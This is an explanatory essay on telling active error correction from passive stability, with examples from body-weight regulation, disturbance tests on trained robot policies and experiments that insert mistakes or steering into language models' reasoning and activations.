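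### Does body weight have a set point?

Adults' weight often stays fairly steady for years, and people who lose weight by dieting tend to regain it. One account is that the brain compares the body's fat stores with a set point and adjusts appetite and energy use to reduce the gap. Another is that weight has only a *settling point*, the weight at which the energy people eat equals the energy they use. Larger bodies use more energy, so weight would stabilise even if nothing measured it, as the temperature did in the leaky room with constant heating.

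By a common estimate, each extra kilogram of body weight uses about 24 kilocalories a day. Someone who permanently ate an extra 240 kilocalories a day would therefore gain about 10 kilograms over several years and then stop gaining. If they went back to their old diet, their weight would gradually return to its earlier level. Regaining weight after a diet doesn't distinguish active correction from passive stability, because both predict it.

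Altering a suspected sensor reading is more informative. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and its level in the blood falls when people lose fat. In 1995, Rudolph Leibel and colleagues reported that people who had lost a tenth of their weight used less energy than expected for their new size, while people who had gained a tenth used more than expected. The same group later restored leptin to its earlier level in people who had lost weight, which reversed much of the fall in energy use even though the lost fat had not returned. The few children born unable to make leptin eat voraciously and become severely obese, and leptin injections reduce their appetite and weight.

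These experiments show that the body responds to a signal about its fat stores, at least when the signal is low. They give much less support to a set point that also prevents weight gain. Most people with obesity already have high leptin levels, and extra leptin usually has little effect on them. Average weight has also risen in many countries since the 1970s. Food has become cheaper and more plentiful over that time, so a higher settling point easily explains the increase. Defenders of the set point can reply that it has risen too, but this only redescribes the weight gain unless they can measure the set point separately from weight. John Speakman and others have proposed a compromise in which the body resists weight changes beyond a lower and an upper limit, and weight settles passively between them.

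The diabetes drug canagliflozin acts much like a hidden, steady load. It makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, so people lose energy without noticing. In 2016, David Polidori, Kevin Hall and colleagues used weight records from a year-long trial of the drug to estimate how much people were eating. For each kilogram they had lost, people ate about 100 kilocalories a day more than before. This counts against the simplest settling-point account, in which weight does not affect appetite.

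A record of weight and eating does not reveal a set point, however. Suppose that somebody weighing W kilograms eats 2,500 + 100 (70 − W) kilocalories a day. This looks like proportional control with a set point of 70 kilograms, but it can also be written as 3,500 + 100 (60 − W), which looks like control with a set point of 60. Both simplify to 9,500 − 100W, so no such record could tell them apart. Trials of newer weight-loss drugs have the same problem. In a trial of semaglutide, people regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping treatment. The drug might have temporarily lowered a set point, or it might have reduced appetite and so moved the settling point.

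Fat may not be the only relevant variable. In 2018, John-Olov Jansson and colleagues implanted capsules in rats and mice. Animals with capsules weighing 15 per cent of their body weight lost more weight than those with light capsules, as though compensating for the load. In mice that lacked most of one type of bone cell, the heavy capsules did not have this effect. The experiment follows Powers's procedure closely, since the researchers disturbed weight without adding fat and then removed a possible sensor. The results suggest that rodents respond to the load on their skeletons, but do not show whether they compare that load with a target.

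## What happens when trained robot policies are disturbed?

In simulation, researchers can interfere with a trained robot's policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, in ways that biologists rarely can with an animal. They can freeze the robot's camera images, shift its arm mid-movement or replay old commands, and then repeat the run hundreds of times. But most experiments record only whether the robot completed its task, and it can succeed after a disturbance without correcting any error. The policy may be repeating a motion memorised in training, which works as long as the objects are in their usual places. Or the mechanics of the body may stabilise the robot, as springy legs seem to stabilise the cockroach.

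### Running without observations

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, got simulated robots to run, hop and swim with a policy that receives no observations. It swings each joint back and forth according to

desired angle = a sin(θ + φ) + b

Here θ advances at one of two fixed speeds, depending on whether the sine is positive, and an automatic search tuned the constants. A computer could work out every desired angle before the run starts. On five standard tasks, this policy did about as well as policies trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, even though those policies observe the robot's state throughout. It did worse than policies trained with another algorithm, SAC. The tasks included a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, which one might expect to fall over without feedback about their balance.

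In these robots, a simple controller at each joint compares the desired angle with the actual one and computes a torque to correct the error. But nothing measures whether the body is tipping, so a robot can correct errors in its joint angles while its balance depends on mechanics alone.

Raffin and colleagues also added noise to one sensor or fixed its reading at zero or a large value. The policy without observations was unaffected, while the SAC policies got much worse. Yet SAC policies trained with noise on that sensor still performed well, which suggests that the task doesn't require the sensor. So when a reading changes, a policy may fail merely because it is sensitive to an input it doesn't need. The biased sensor on the motor-driven mass gave better evidence of correction, because the mass missed its target by exactly the size of the bias.

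Random pushes, about 50 per run, affected the policy that received no observations. Its mechanical stability had limits, and it could not respond when a push exceeded them.

### The design of LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a much broader test. It extends LIBERO, a popular set of tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects, for example by putting cream cheese in a basket. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight of the tasks. Most were vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Others were "world-action" models, which build on predictions of how a scene will develop.

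The researchers made 22 kinds of change before a run, such as moving an object, tilting a camera or rewording the instruction. They made another 20 kinds during the run. For example, they moved the object as the arm approached it, put an obstacle in the arm's path, or held the gripper open so that the first grasp failed.

With no changes, the policies completed between 63.8 and 98.5 per cent of their runs. Changes made before a run lowered each policy's average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes made during the run lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points. Some policies still reached for an object's usual position after the researchers had moved the object, and made the usual grasping motion after the researchers had removed it. Replacing the instruction with meaningless text barely changed the movements.

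These failures look like memorised motion, but the researchers caution that they don't prove it. A policy might correct errors well only when objects are near their familiar positions, just as a thermostat with a weak heater fails on the coldest days.

Success also varied widely between disturbances, which the averages don't show. LingBot-VA, a world-action model, had the highest average success under changes during a run, at 81.8 per cent. It usually coped with obstacles. But when the researchers took an object out of the arm's grip and put it back on the table, as though the arm had dropped it, LingBot-VA succeeded in less than 2 per cent of runs in every group of tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in about 65 per cent of such runs.

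### Comparing a policy with a recording

For five of the policies, the researchers also replayed commands recorded in an undisturbed run. They call this "Retry" and present it as a possible way to recover, but it is more useful as an open-loop comparison for the policy. The replay uses the same arm, physics and low-level control as the policy, but no new observations.

Nine of the 20 disturbances, including dimmed lights, a temporarily blocked view and a reworded instruction, left the robot, the target object and its destination alone. For three of the five policies, the recording succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of these runs. So when a policy succeeds under dimmed lights, a recording could have succeeded too.

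When the target object moved, the recording almost always failed, as one would expect. The most informative cases are those in which the recording fails and the policy succeeds:

| Disturbance | Success of the five policies | Success of their recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open on the first grasp | 86 to 95% | 2 to 7% |
| Arm's joints jump to a new position | 63 to 93% | 2 to 18% |

The recordings scored low, so neither the physics nor the low-level control absorbed these disturbances. The policies must have used new observations, either camera images or joint readings. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that trained policies correct errors. It is stronger for the shifted joints than for the failed grasp, because a fixed motion that always grasped twice might also pass the grasp test.

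Moving the camera had the opposite effect. Nothing on the table changed, so replaying π0.5's recording succeeded in 98.8 per cent of runs, but π0.5 itself succeeded in only 16.3 per cent. This resembles biasing the sensor on the motor-driven mass, and it shows that the images strongly affect what the arm does. The benchmark records only success or failure, so it doesn't show whether π0.5 normally uses the images to correct errors. If it does, the hand should miss by a distance and in a direction that match the camera's shift.

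### Freezing the camera images

The researchers also tested the use of new images directly, by freezing them. For each of the five policies and each disturbance, they compared four success rates:

1. The policy performs the task undisturbed, with live images (S₀,live).
2. It performs the task undisturbed, but at some point the images freeze. It keeps receiving the same view for one-eighth as many decisions as a normal run takes, and then live images return (S₀,freeze).
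3. The researchers apply the disturbance and leave the images live (S₁,live).
4. They freeze the images just before the disturbance, so that the policy at first receives no picture of what has changed (S₁,freeze).

The *feedback gain* is

G = (S₁,live − S₁,freeze) − (S₀,live − S₀,freeze)

The first bracket is the benefit of live images during a disturbance, and the second is their benefit in an ordinary run. Averaged over all disturbances, the gain ranged from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model. Three individual results show why these averages are hard to interpret. The success rates are percentages, and small discrepancies in the gain come from rounding.

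| Policy and disturbance | Undisturbed, live | Undisturbed, frozen | Disturbed, live | Disturbed, frozen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, object moves before the grasp | 97.1 | 45.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 | −46.1 |
| π0.5, object drops on the way | 93.3 | 88.1 | 65.3 | 19.4 | +40.7 |
| Cosmos Policy, obstacle appears | 97.5 | 82.5 | 9.0 | 50.0 | −56.1 |

A negative gain means that live images helped less during the disturbance than in an ordinary run, though they may still have helped. When the object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and in none with frozen images. Freezing the images therefore lowered its success rate by 5.4 points, the largest drop possible. Given the other three success rates, −46.1 was the highest possible gain. This floor effect lowers the gain wherever a disturbance makes a task nearly impossible for a policy.

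A gain of zero isn't a sign of good feedback either. A policy that ignored its images would do equally well with live and frozen ones, so both brackets would be zero and its gain would be higher than the average for any of the five policies. By this measure, a policy that only memorised its movements scores higher than one that relies on its images and fails when the object moves.

Frozen images can also mislead a policy. As the arm moves, they continue to show it in its old position, so the policy may repeat a movement it has already made. The frozen sensor on the motor-driven mass had a similar effect. When the images froze shortly before FastWAM, a world-action model, put the object down, its success rate fell from 97.8 to 52.5 per cent, although nothing had disturbed the task. Frozen images were worse than none in this case, since FastWAM's recording, which used no images, succeeded about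 99 per cent of the time when nothing physical had changed.

When an obstacle appeared, Cosmos Policy, another world-action model, did much better with frozen images than with live ones. Seeing an unfamiliar object may have disrupted its movements. But replaying the recording got the arm past the obstacle in only 15 per cent of runs, so the policy must have moved differently from usual with frozen images. The frozen picture may have delayed the arm or led it along another route.

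Something about how the researchers ran these tests may also have halved OpenVLA-OFT's success. With nothing physical disturbed, it typically succeeded in about 48 per cent of runs with frozen images and 49 per cent when the researchers replayed its recording. The other policies' recordings did roughly as well as the policies themselves, so OpenVLA-OFT's recording should have succeeded in about 97 per cent of runs. If the tests did halve its success, the average gain of −19.8 is weak evidence about its use of images.

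The test with a dropped object gives the clearest result. Live images helped all five policies to recover the object, and π0.5's success rate fell from 65.3 to 19.4 per cent when the images were frozen. In undisturbed runs, freezing the images lowered π0.5's success rate by only about 5 points, so the harm from stale images alone can't easily explain the larger drop. However, the freeze only delays the information, because live images return later in the run. When the object moved before the grasp, π0.5 still succeeded in 41.3 per cent of runs with frozen images, compared with 50.4 per cent with live ones, presumably because it often had time to respond after the freeze.

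### Looking more often, pausing and resetting

Each policy produces a short sequence of actions from one observation, and the arm carries out some or all of it before the policy receives another. The sequence is ten actions long for π0.5 and 32 for FastWAM. The researchers varied how much of the sequence the arm carried out, using five disturbances that required a new plan. Average success was 21.6 per cent when the arm carried out the whole sequence, 24.1 per cent when it carried out half, and 19.2 per cent when it carried out an eighth.

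More frequent observations tended to help FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, but Anchor-Align, a policy designed for robustness, did better with longer intervals between observations. The failures therefore seem to come more from how the policies use new images than from how seldom they receive them. Frequent replanning may also hurt performance if the policy abandons each plan halfway through to start a new one.

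Pausing the arm after a disturbance raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five policies. With the pause, Cosmos Policy succeeded in exactly 98.1 per cent of runs under 16 of the 20 disturbances, slightly more often than with no disturbance. The simplest explanation for such uniform results is that the disturbance was over by the time the arm moved again. Pausing would then be a way of avoiding disturbances, like Ashby's tortoise shell, and the higher success rates would be little evidence that the policies can correct errors when given time.

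In another test, the researchers returned the arm to where it was before the disturbance. On average this made little difference, except to OpenVLA-OFT, which did much worse. Resetting did help after the arm's joints had jumped, raising π0.5's success rate from 78.3 to 96.3 per cent. Because resetting completely undoes the displacement, the 18-point difference roughly measures how often π0.5 failed to correct it alone.

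Some combinations of disturbances suggest that these corrections are fragile. π0.5 succeeded in 65.3 per cent of runs with a dropped object and 94.2 per cent with a reworded instruction. If the two disturbances caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 62 per cent of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 17.5 per cent. The new wording left the goal unchanged, so π0.5's ability to recover a dropped object depends on more than the gap between where the object is and where it should be.

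Further training on 800 examples with disturbances and 800 ordinary ones improved some of π0.5's responses much more than others. On tasks left out of this training, its success rate with obstacles rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent, but its success rate with a shifted camera rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent. This looks more like learning separate responses to particular disturbances than learning a general ability to correct errors. A test for the general ability should use disturbances that the policy never met in training.

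### Inferring feedback from behaviour alone

In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025) trained a network of artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do, to control a simulated arm with six joints. In one test, the target jumped to a new position whenever the hand came close. The hand quickly turned towards the new position and usually reached it, without further training. Huebotter and colleagues concluded that the policy "implements a reactive feedback strategy" and had not merely memorised a trajectory.

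Moving the target rules out a single memorised trajectory, but it doesn't show that the policy corrects the arm's position. The policy receives the target's coordinates as an input, so moving the target is like turning the dial on a thermostat. The earlier machine with a motorised spring anchor also followed its dial, although nothing measured the position of the mass. To show correction, an experimenter would need to leave the target alone and interfere with the arm's position readings, which are another input. The network's design makes feedback likely, but nobody cut or biased those readings in this test.

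The hand also tended to wobble slightly around the target. Huebotter and colleagues suggest several causes, including training that did not specifically encourage stopping. Either feedback with too little damping or a lightly damped spring would produce a similar wobble.

Staying on course despite poor images is even weaker evidence of agency. In *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a policy around a fixed simulation of 136 neurons from the worm *C. elegans*. When they added noise to the camera images, the simulated neurons' activity stayed close to its normal course. When they replaced the worm circuit with other kinds of network, the networks' activity strayed much further.

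This shows that the circuit is insensitive to noise, but a policy that ignored its images would be even less sensitive. Qian and colleagues also moved the objects in front of a real arm that had to push a cup. The policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 normally. Those 15 successes could be evidence of correction if the objects had moved far enough for the usual push to miss. Replaying the usual push in the same trials would show whether it misses.

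### An information measure for disturbed robots

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, look for disturbances in the statistical relationship between a robot's observations and actions. Let S be the robot's observation, A its action and S′ its next observation. Their measure, which they call bipredictability, is

P = I(S,A;S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

The numerator of P is the information that the observation and action together give about what comes next. The denominator is the sum of the entropies of the observation, the action and what comes next. P cannot exceed 0.5.

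The experiment tested 21 policies trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, under eight disturbances each. Two were pushes of different strengths, one was a 10 per cent increase in gravity, and five added noise to the sensors or motors. An alarm went off when P, or any of three related quantities, strayed more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. This rule detected the disturbance in 89.3 per cent of the 168 trials, compared with 44.0 per cent when it was applied to the robot's reward.

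Some of these alarms may have been false. Random variation, if it follows a bell curve, crosses such a threshold about once in 370 readings, and each trial had roughly 700 overlapping readings of each of the four quantities after the disturbance began. Hafez and colleagues did not count how often the alarm went off on undisturbed robots. Still, alarms based on each quantity alone detected about 70 per cent of the disturbances, well above the figure for reward.

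The alarm detects a change in how observations, actions and outcomes are related, but it doesn't show whether the robot corrected anything. Roughening the bowl under a rolling marble would also change how the marble's successive positions are related, even though the marble doesn't correct its path.

A companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), reports an average P of 0.33 for the trained robots and about 0.48 for a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. It attributes the robots' lower average to their ability to choose actions.

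Much of the difference could come from how they define P. They treat the pendulum as having no action, so H(A) is zero. Suppose a system's observation has 4 bits of entropy, and the current and next observations determine each other exactly. Without an action, P is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If the experimenter labels another 4-bit signal that the observation fully determines as the "action", the numerator is still 4 but the denominator is 12, so P falls to 0.33. The signal could be a motor's force or the pull of a spring. The spring machine and the motor machine move identically and apply identical forces, so they have the same P if the experimenter labels the force as an action in both or in neither.

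Hafez and colleagues also use an asymmetry between predicting forwards and backwards as a sign of agency:

ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′)

The asymmetry was −0.56 for the robots and almost zero for the pendulum. By the rules of entropy, this asymmetry, ΔH, equals H(S′) − H(S) − H(A|S), where S is the observation, A is the action and S′ is the next observation. Over a long record, S and S′ have nearly the same entropy, because each S′ is also the next S. The asymmetry is therefore roughly −H(A|S), the uncertainty that remains about the action once the observation is known. A precise motor that always gave the same response to the same reading would score zero, while a spring whose anchor shook at random would not. So the asymmetry measures how much the actions vary for a given observation, whether or not they correct anything.

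The pendulum is also an unhelpful comparison for passive stability because it had no friction and so never settled into a resting state. A damped pendulum or a marble in a bowl would better test whether P can distinguish control from an attractor.

### Constant loads, memory and edited plans

The increase in gravity was a steady load, but Hafez and colleagues measured the alarm's response, not how far the robot's speed or posture stayed from normal. In 2022, Daniel Weber, Maximilian Schenke and Oliver Wallscheid measured the error that remains with learned controllers in two electrical engineering problems where a controller has to hold a quantity at a target value. Ordinary learned controllers left a steady error, much as the proportional heater did. Adding a part that accumulates a signal over time, modelled on integral control, reduced this error by up to 52 per cent. Learning from experience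 therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will remove a constant error, even when it observes the error throughout.

Memory can help a policy adapt. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using a network that carries information from one moment to the next. Partway through simulated runs, researchers erased this memory, changed the physics or disabled a joint. Flipping the cube took longer at first, but later flips became faster again even though the network's trained connections stayed fixed. This suggests that the memory held information about how the hand and cube behaved. It doesn't show that the memory accumulated an error, because a stored estimate of the physics could have the same effect.

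Researchers have also edited goals and plans inside game-playing networks. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. They found 11 groups of internal values that tracked the cheese's location. Changing these values could draw the mouse towards a place without cheese, though not reliably. This partly meets Flint's idea of retargetability, since a small change gave the network a new target, but the network was less able to reach it than the cheese.

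Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. They found internal signals that indicated, square by square, which way the network would later move and push the boxes. They could make the network follow a different route by altering these signals, so the signals helped determine the route. This doesn't show whether the network corrects errors. Testing that would also require moving the player off the edited route and seeing whether it returned to that route or to the original one.

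Several other interventions are missing from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* and from the robot experiments by Raffin, Huebotter, Qian, Hafez and their colleagues:

- None of them applies steady forces of several sizes to a robot's hand and measures how far from the target it settles. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* leaves out forces almost entirely, and doesn't vary mass, friction or stiffness.
- None shifts a camera or position sensor by a known distance and checks whether the hand misses by a matching amount.
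- None replaces live images with moving images from another run of the same task. This would remove information about the present disturbance without showing the policy an arm that never moves.
- None changes an internal representation of the target and then pushes the arm, to find out whether it returns to the new target.

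## When a language model returns to its course, is it correcting an error?

Researchers can disturb a language model in ways they have rarely tried on robots. They can write a mistake into its answer, or add a constant disturbance to its internal activity, and see whether it returns to the question. Some models do, but language models are trained to continue text plausibly, so they might return only because on-topic text is the most likely continuation.

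### Text as a state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the lengthened text becomes the next input. The trained connections stay fixed, so the state of this loop is the text so far, which determines the probabilities of whatever follows. The model computes its internal activity, called *activations*, from that text, so the activations add nothing to the state unless an experimenter interferes with them.

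An inserted mistake changes the model's state once, but the mistake stays in the text, so recovery can only mean that the later text comes out as it would have without it. Altering the activations at every token is closer to a constant disturbance. A distracting instruction is harder to classify because it may change the target. If it does, a model that obeys it has not gone off course, just as a thermostat isn't malfunctioning when it follows a new setting.

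A language model may return to its course because something in it detects that the text has gone wrong and changes what comes next, or because some continuations are so likely that the text moves towards them whatever the deviation was. Both explanations require the model to read its own output, just as a spring's pull depends on where the mass is. But if the model detects errors, it should treat a right step and a wrong one differently even when they look alike. It should also start "correcting" text that has nothing wrong with it if an experimenter induces a false internal error signal.

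### Cycles and recurring endings

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The versions soon alternated between two forms. In one example, GPT-4o-mini changed "safeguard" to "protection" and back. The researchers scored each chain by how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. This may happen because paraphrasing is reversible, so the previous version is always a good paraphrase of the current one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a paraphrase different from both, the cycle had three steps instead of two.

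The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues switched between four models or four prompts. Editing 5 per cent of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

The return looks like passive settling. In the basic experiment the model receives only the latest version, so it cannot measure how far the text has strayed from the original. If somebody changed "51 senators" to "61", the chain would probably keep alternating between two versions, both with 61. The edits also don't show that a chain returns to the *same* two sentences, because the score compares versions within one disturbed chain. To test this, an experimenter could edit one version once and compare the later versions with those from an undisturbed chain.

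Conversations between models also have recurring endings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, describes 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of Opus 4. In 90 to 100 per cent of such conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to spiritual language, emoji or silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Opus 4 also reached it within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role. But copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage.

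Other companies' models also do this. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between two copies of each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the same state in the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

These open-ended conversations showed that many starting points lead to the same ending, but nobody pushed the models off course to see whether they came back. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) came closer to that test by pairing different models, so that each disturbed the other throughout. It mapped the messages of 20-turn debates to points in a space where similar texts lie close together. Debates between copies of one model ended in a region characteristic of that model.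 When GPT-4.1 nano debated a different model, its last message moved about two-thirds of the way towards the partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku's moved about a quarter of the way.

A steady load partly displaces both a passive spring and a motor that corrects its position by proportional control, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether a model is correcting an error. Replacing its partner halfway through the conversation with a copy of the model would at least show whether the conversation returns to its course. To detect correction, an experimenter would then have to find an internal signal that tracks the deviation and give it a false value.

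### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how 14 open models without special training in reasoning handle the same mistake in the user's message and in their own reply. In Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the mistake. When the user only asks the question and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply, the model leaves the mistake uncorrected and stops.

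Tsui measures this "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer in 20 per cent of cases of the first kind and 80 per cent of the second, its blind spot would be 75 per cent. The average blind spot across three sets of problems was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let outsiders write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

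The models clearly had the information needed to give the right answer. But accuracy alone doesn't show that they detected the mistake in the user's message, because they could have solved the problem afresh in the new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text contains the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76 per cent. Tsui also found that activations differed between the two conditions. Shifting them towards the user's-message condition made two models correct more of their "own" mistakes, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect.

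These interventions make the model more likely to revise its answer, but not necessarily by making it detect an error. The blind spot covers only text that contains mistakes, so the experiments still need a control that applies the same "Wait", or the same shift, after a *correct* answer. If the model then abandoned correct answers as readily as wrong ones, it would only have become more likely to change its answers. If it checked the correct answers and kept them, that would support the view that it is correcting errors.

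### Mistakes inserted into reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Two early studies inserted mistakes into this reasoning and interpreted the same result differently. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) took an unchanged final answer as a sign that the model might be ignoring its written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) altered a number in correct reasoning, typically by one to three, and examined how models recovered. A right answer after an inserted mistake could therefore mean that the model corrected the mistake or that it ignored the written reasoning.

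In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes at the start of four open models' reasoning, and found that the models often recovered without any correction in their written reasoning. In one case, after the inserted mistake 3 + 4 = 6, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning ended with $20, but its final answer was the correct $18. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave right answers after uncorrected reasoning in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and corrected the mistake openly in less than 6 per cent. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 42.7 per cent and silently in 20.1 per cent.

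The silent recoveries almost disappeared when the mistakes were the models' own rather than inserted. The DeepSeek models correctly answered only about 7 to 11 per cent of the GSM8K problems on which they made such mistakes. Natural mistakes probably occur on problems that a model finds hard, whereas most of the inserted ones were in problems that it could already solve. A model that ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again would show the same pattern.

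Phan and colleagues tested this possibility by hiding the question, leaving the models only the faulty reasoning to work from. Silent recoveries still occurred, and they also occurred on newly written problems, which the models could not have memorised. These results count against the idea that the models simply start again from the question, although the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question to allow a fresh solution. A better test would be to put 3 + 4 = 6 into a problem that the model can't otherwise solve and check whether later steps use 7.

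They also computed a "critique vector", the average difference between activations in silently recovered answers and in ordinary correct ones. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted mistakes from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50. On unaltered GSM8K problems, subtracting it lowered accuracy only from 57.7 to 50.8 per cent. So the vector affects reasoning in general, but seems to matter more when there is a mistake to recover from. This supports the view that the model is correcting an error, though the two sets of runs started from different accuracies.

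von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used a wider range of disturbances. They took problems that nine reasoning models could all solve, interrupted each model's reasoning at five points and made seven kinds of change. These included a wrong step, a correct step written by another model, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated line of reasoning. Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time.

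After an insertion, the models often wrote something like "Wait". Sentences expressing doubt, normally about 15 per cent of the total, became more common, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Inserting correct steps caused the smallest increase. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B doubted a correct step, checked it and kept it, but rejected a false statement about multiplying by 9. This favours the first explanation, because what the model wrote next depended on whether the inserted text was right. The doubt itself is weaker evidence, since an unfamiliar style could trigger it. The study lacks a control for this, which would compare two steps in the model's own style that differ only in whether they contain a mistake.

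The study also includes part of the control that Tsui's lacked. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a correct step from another model changed accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points, whereas adding it early on after unrelated reasoning improved accuracy by 20.5 points. So "Wait" did not make these models abandon sound reasoning often enough to noticeably change their accuracy. However, these were reasoning models, unlike the ones Tsui tested.

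Paraphrasing a model's reasoning so far, without changing its content, reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 8 per cent and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Perhaps the models lost a habit that helped them correct errors. But paraphrasing also changed much else about the style, so a better test would block only the expressions of doubt. If doubt serves to correct errors, blocking it should lower accuracy much more after an inserted mistake than in undisturbed reasoning.

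### A reading that may control nothing

A model can contain information about its errors without using it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, the classifier would rank the correct one higher about 95 per cent of the time. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect. Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal in the activations to fix the errors but failed, and concluded that it was "diagnostic, not causal".

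This signal may be like the spring machine's position sensor, which drove only a display. It may not even track the error. The classifier already did fairly well, at 79 per cent, after the first step of reasoning, when many of the mistakes had presumably not yet happened, so it could be detecting that a problem is hard. To separate difficulty from error, one could insert a mistake into half of the copies of the same problem and check whether the signal changes at that point.

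*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (November 2026) suggests that the models' main weakness is in detecting errors. Four open models, including Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, were poor at monitoring their own reasoning as they wrote it. When the experimenters inserted expressions of uncertainty, the models tended to turn away from wrong paths. Even when given the error's location, they solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems. The insertions show that the models can respond to a sign of error, but not that they can detect the error themselves. Inserting the same uncertainty into correct reasoning would show whether the models check their work or merely change direction.

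### Recovery from altered activations

Inserted mistakes disturb a model once, but McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed the model at every token. They used a tool that breaks activations down into many components, often with recognisable meanings, and strengthened one irrelevant component. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while strengthening a component associated with body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to optics, so the recovery was incomplete, as it was for the proportional heater.

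Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8 per cent of all replies. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1 per cent of replies. Without the disturbance, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.

To see what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of disturbed replies into an undisturbed copy of the model. The undisturbed copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts succeeded. The disturbed model had restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, with about 50 per cent succeeding. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, without the model detecting any change in its activations. The model could still be correcting an error, as a thermostat does by measuring the room's temperature rather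 than the draught that changed it. But the result doesn't establish this, since "wait" may just be a likely continuation of off-topic text.

A second experiment measured how much on-topic text helps by itself. In 447 recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance, even though the disturbance continued. When the researchers instead gave the disturbed model an on-topic opening of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. On-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5, and this is the half that the second explanation most easily explains. Some of the rest may come from selection, because a restart counted as a recovery only if the new attempt was better, while the supplied openings were not filtered this way. Generating many new continuations from the moment of each restart, and scoring all of them, would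 remove this advantage.

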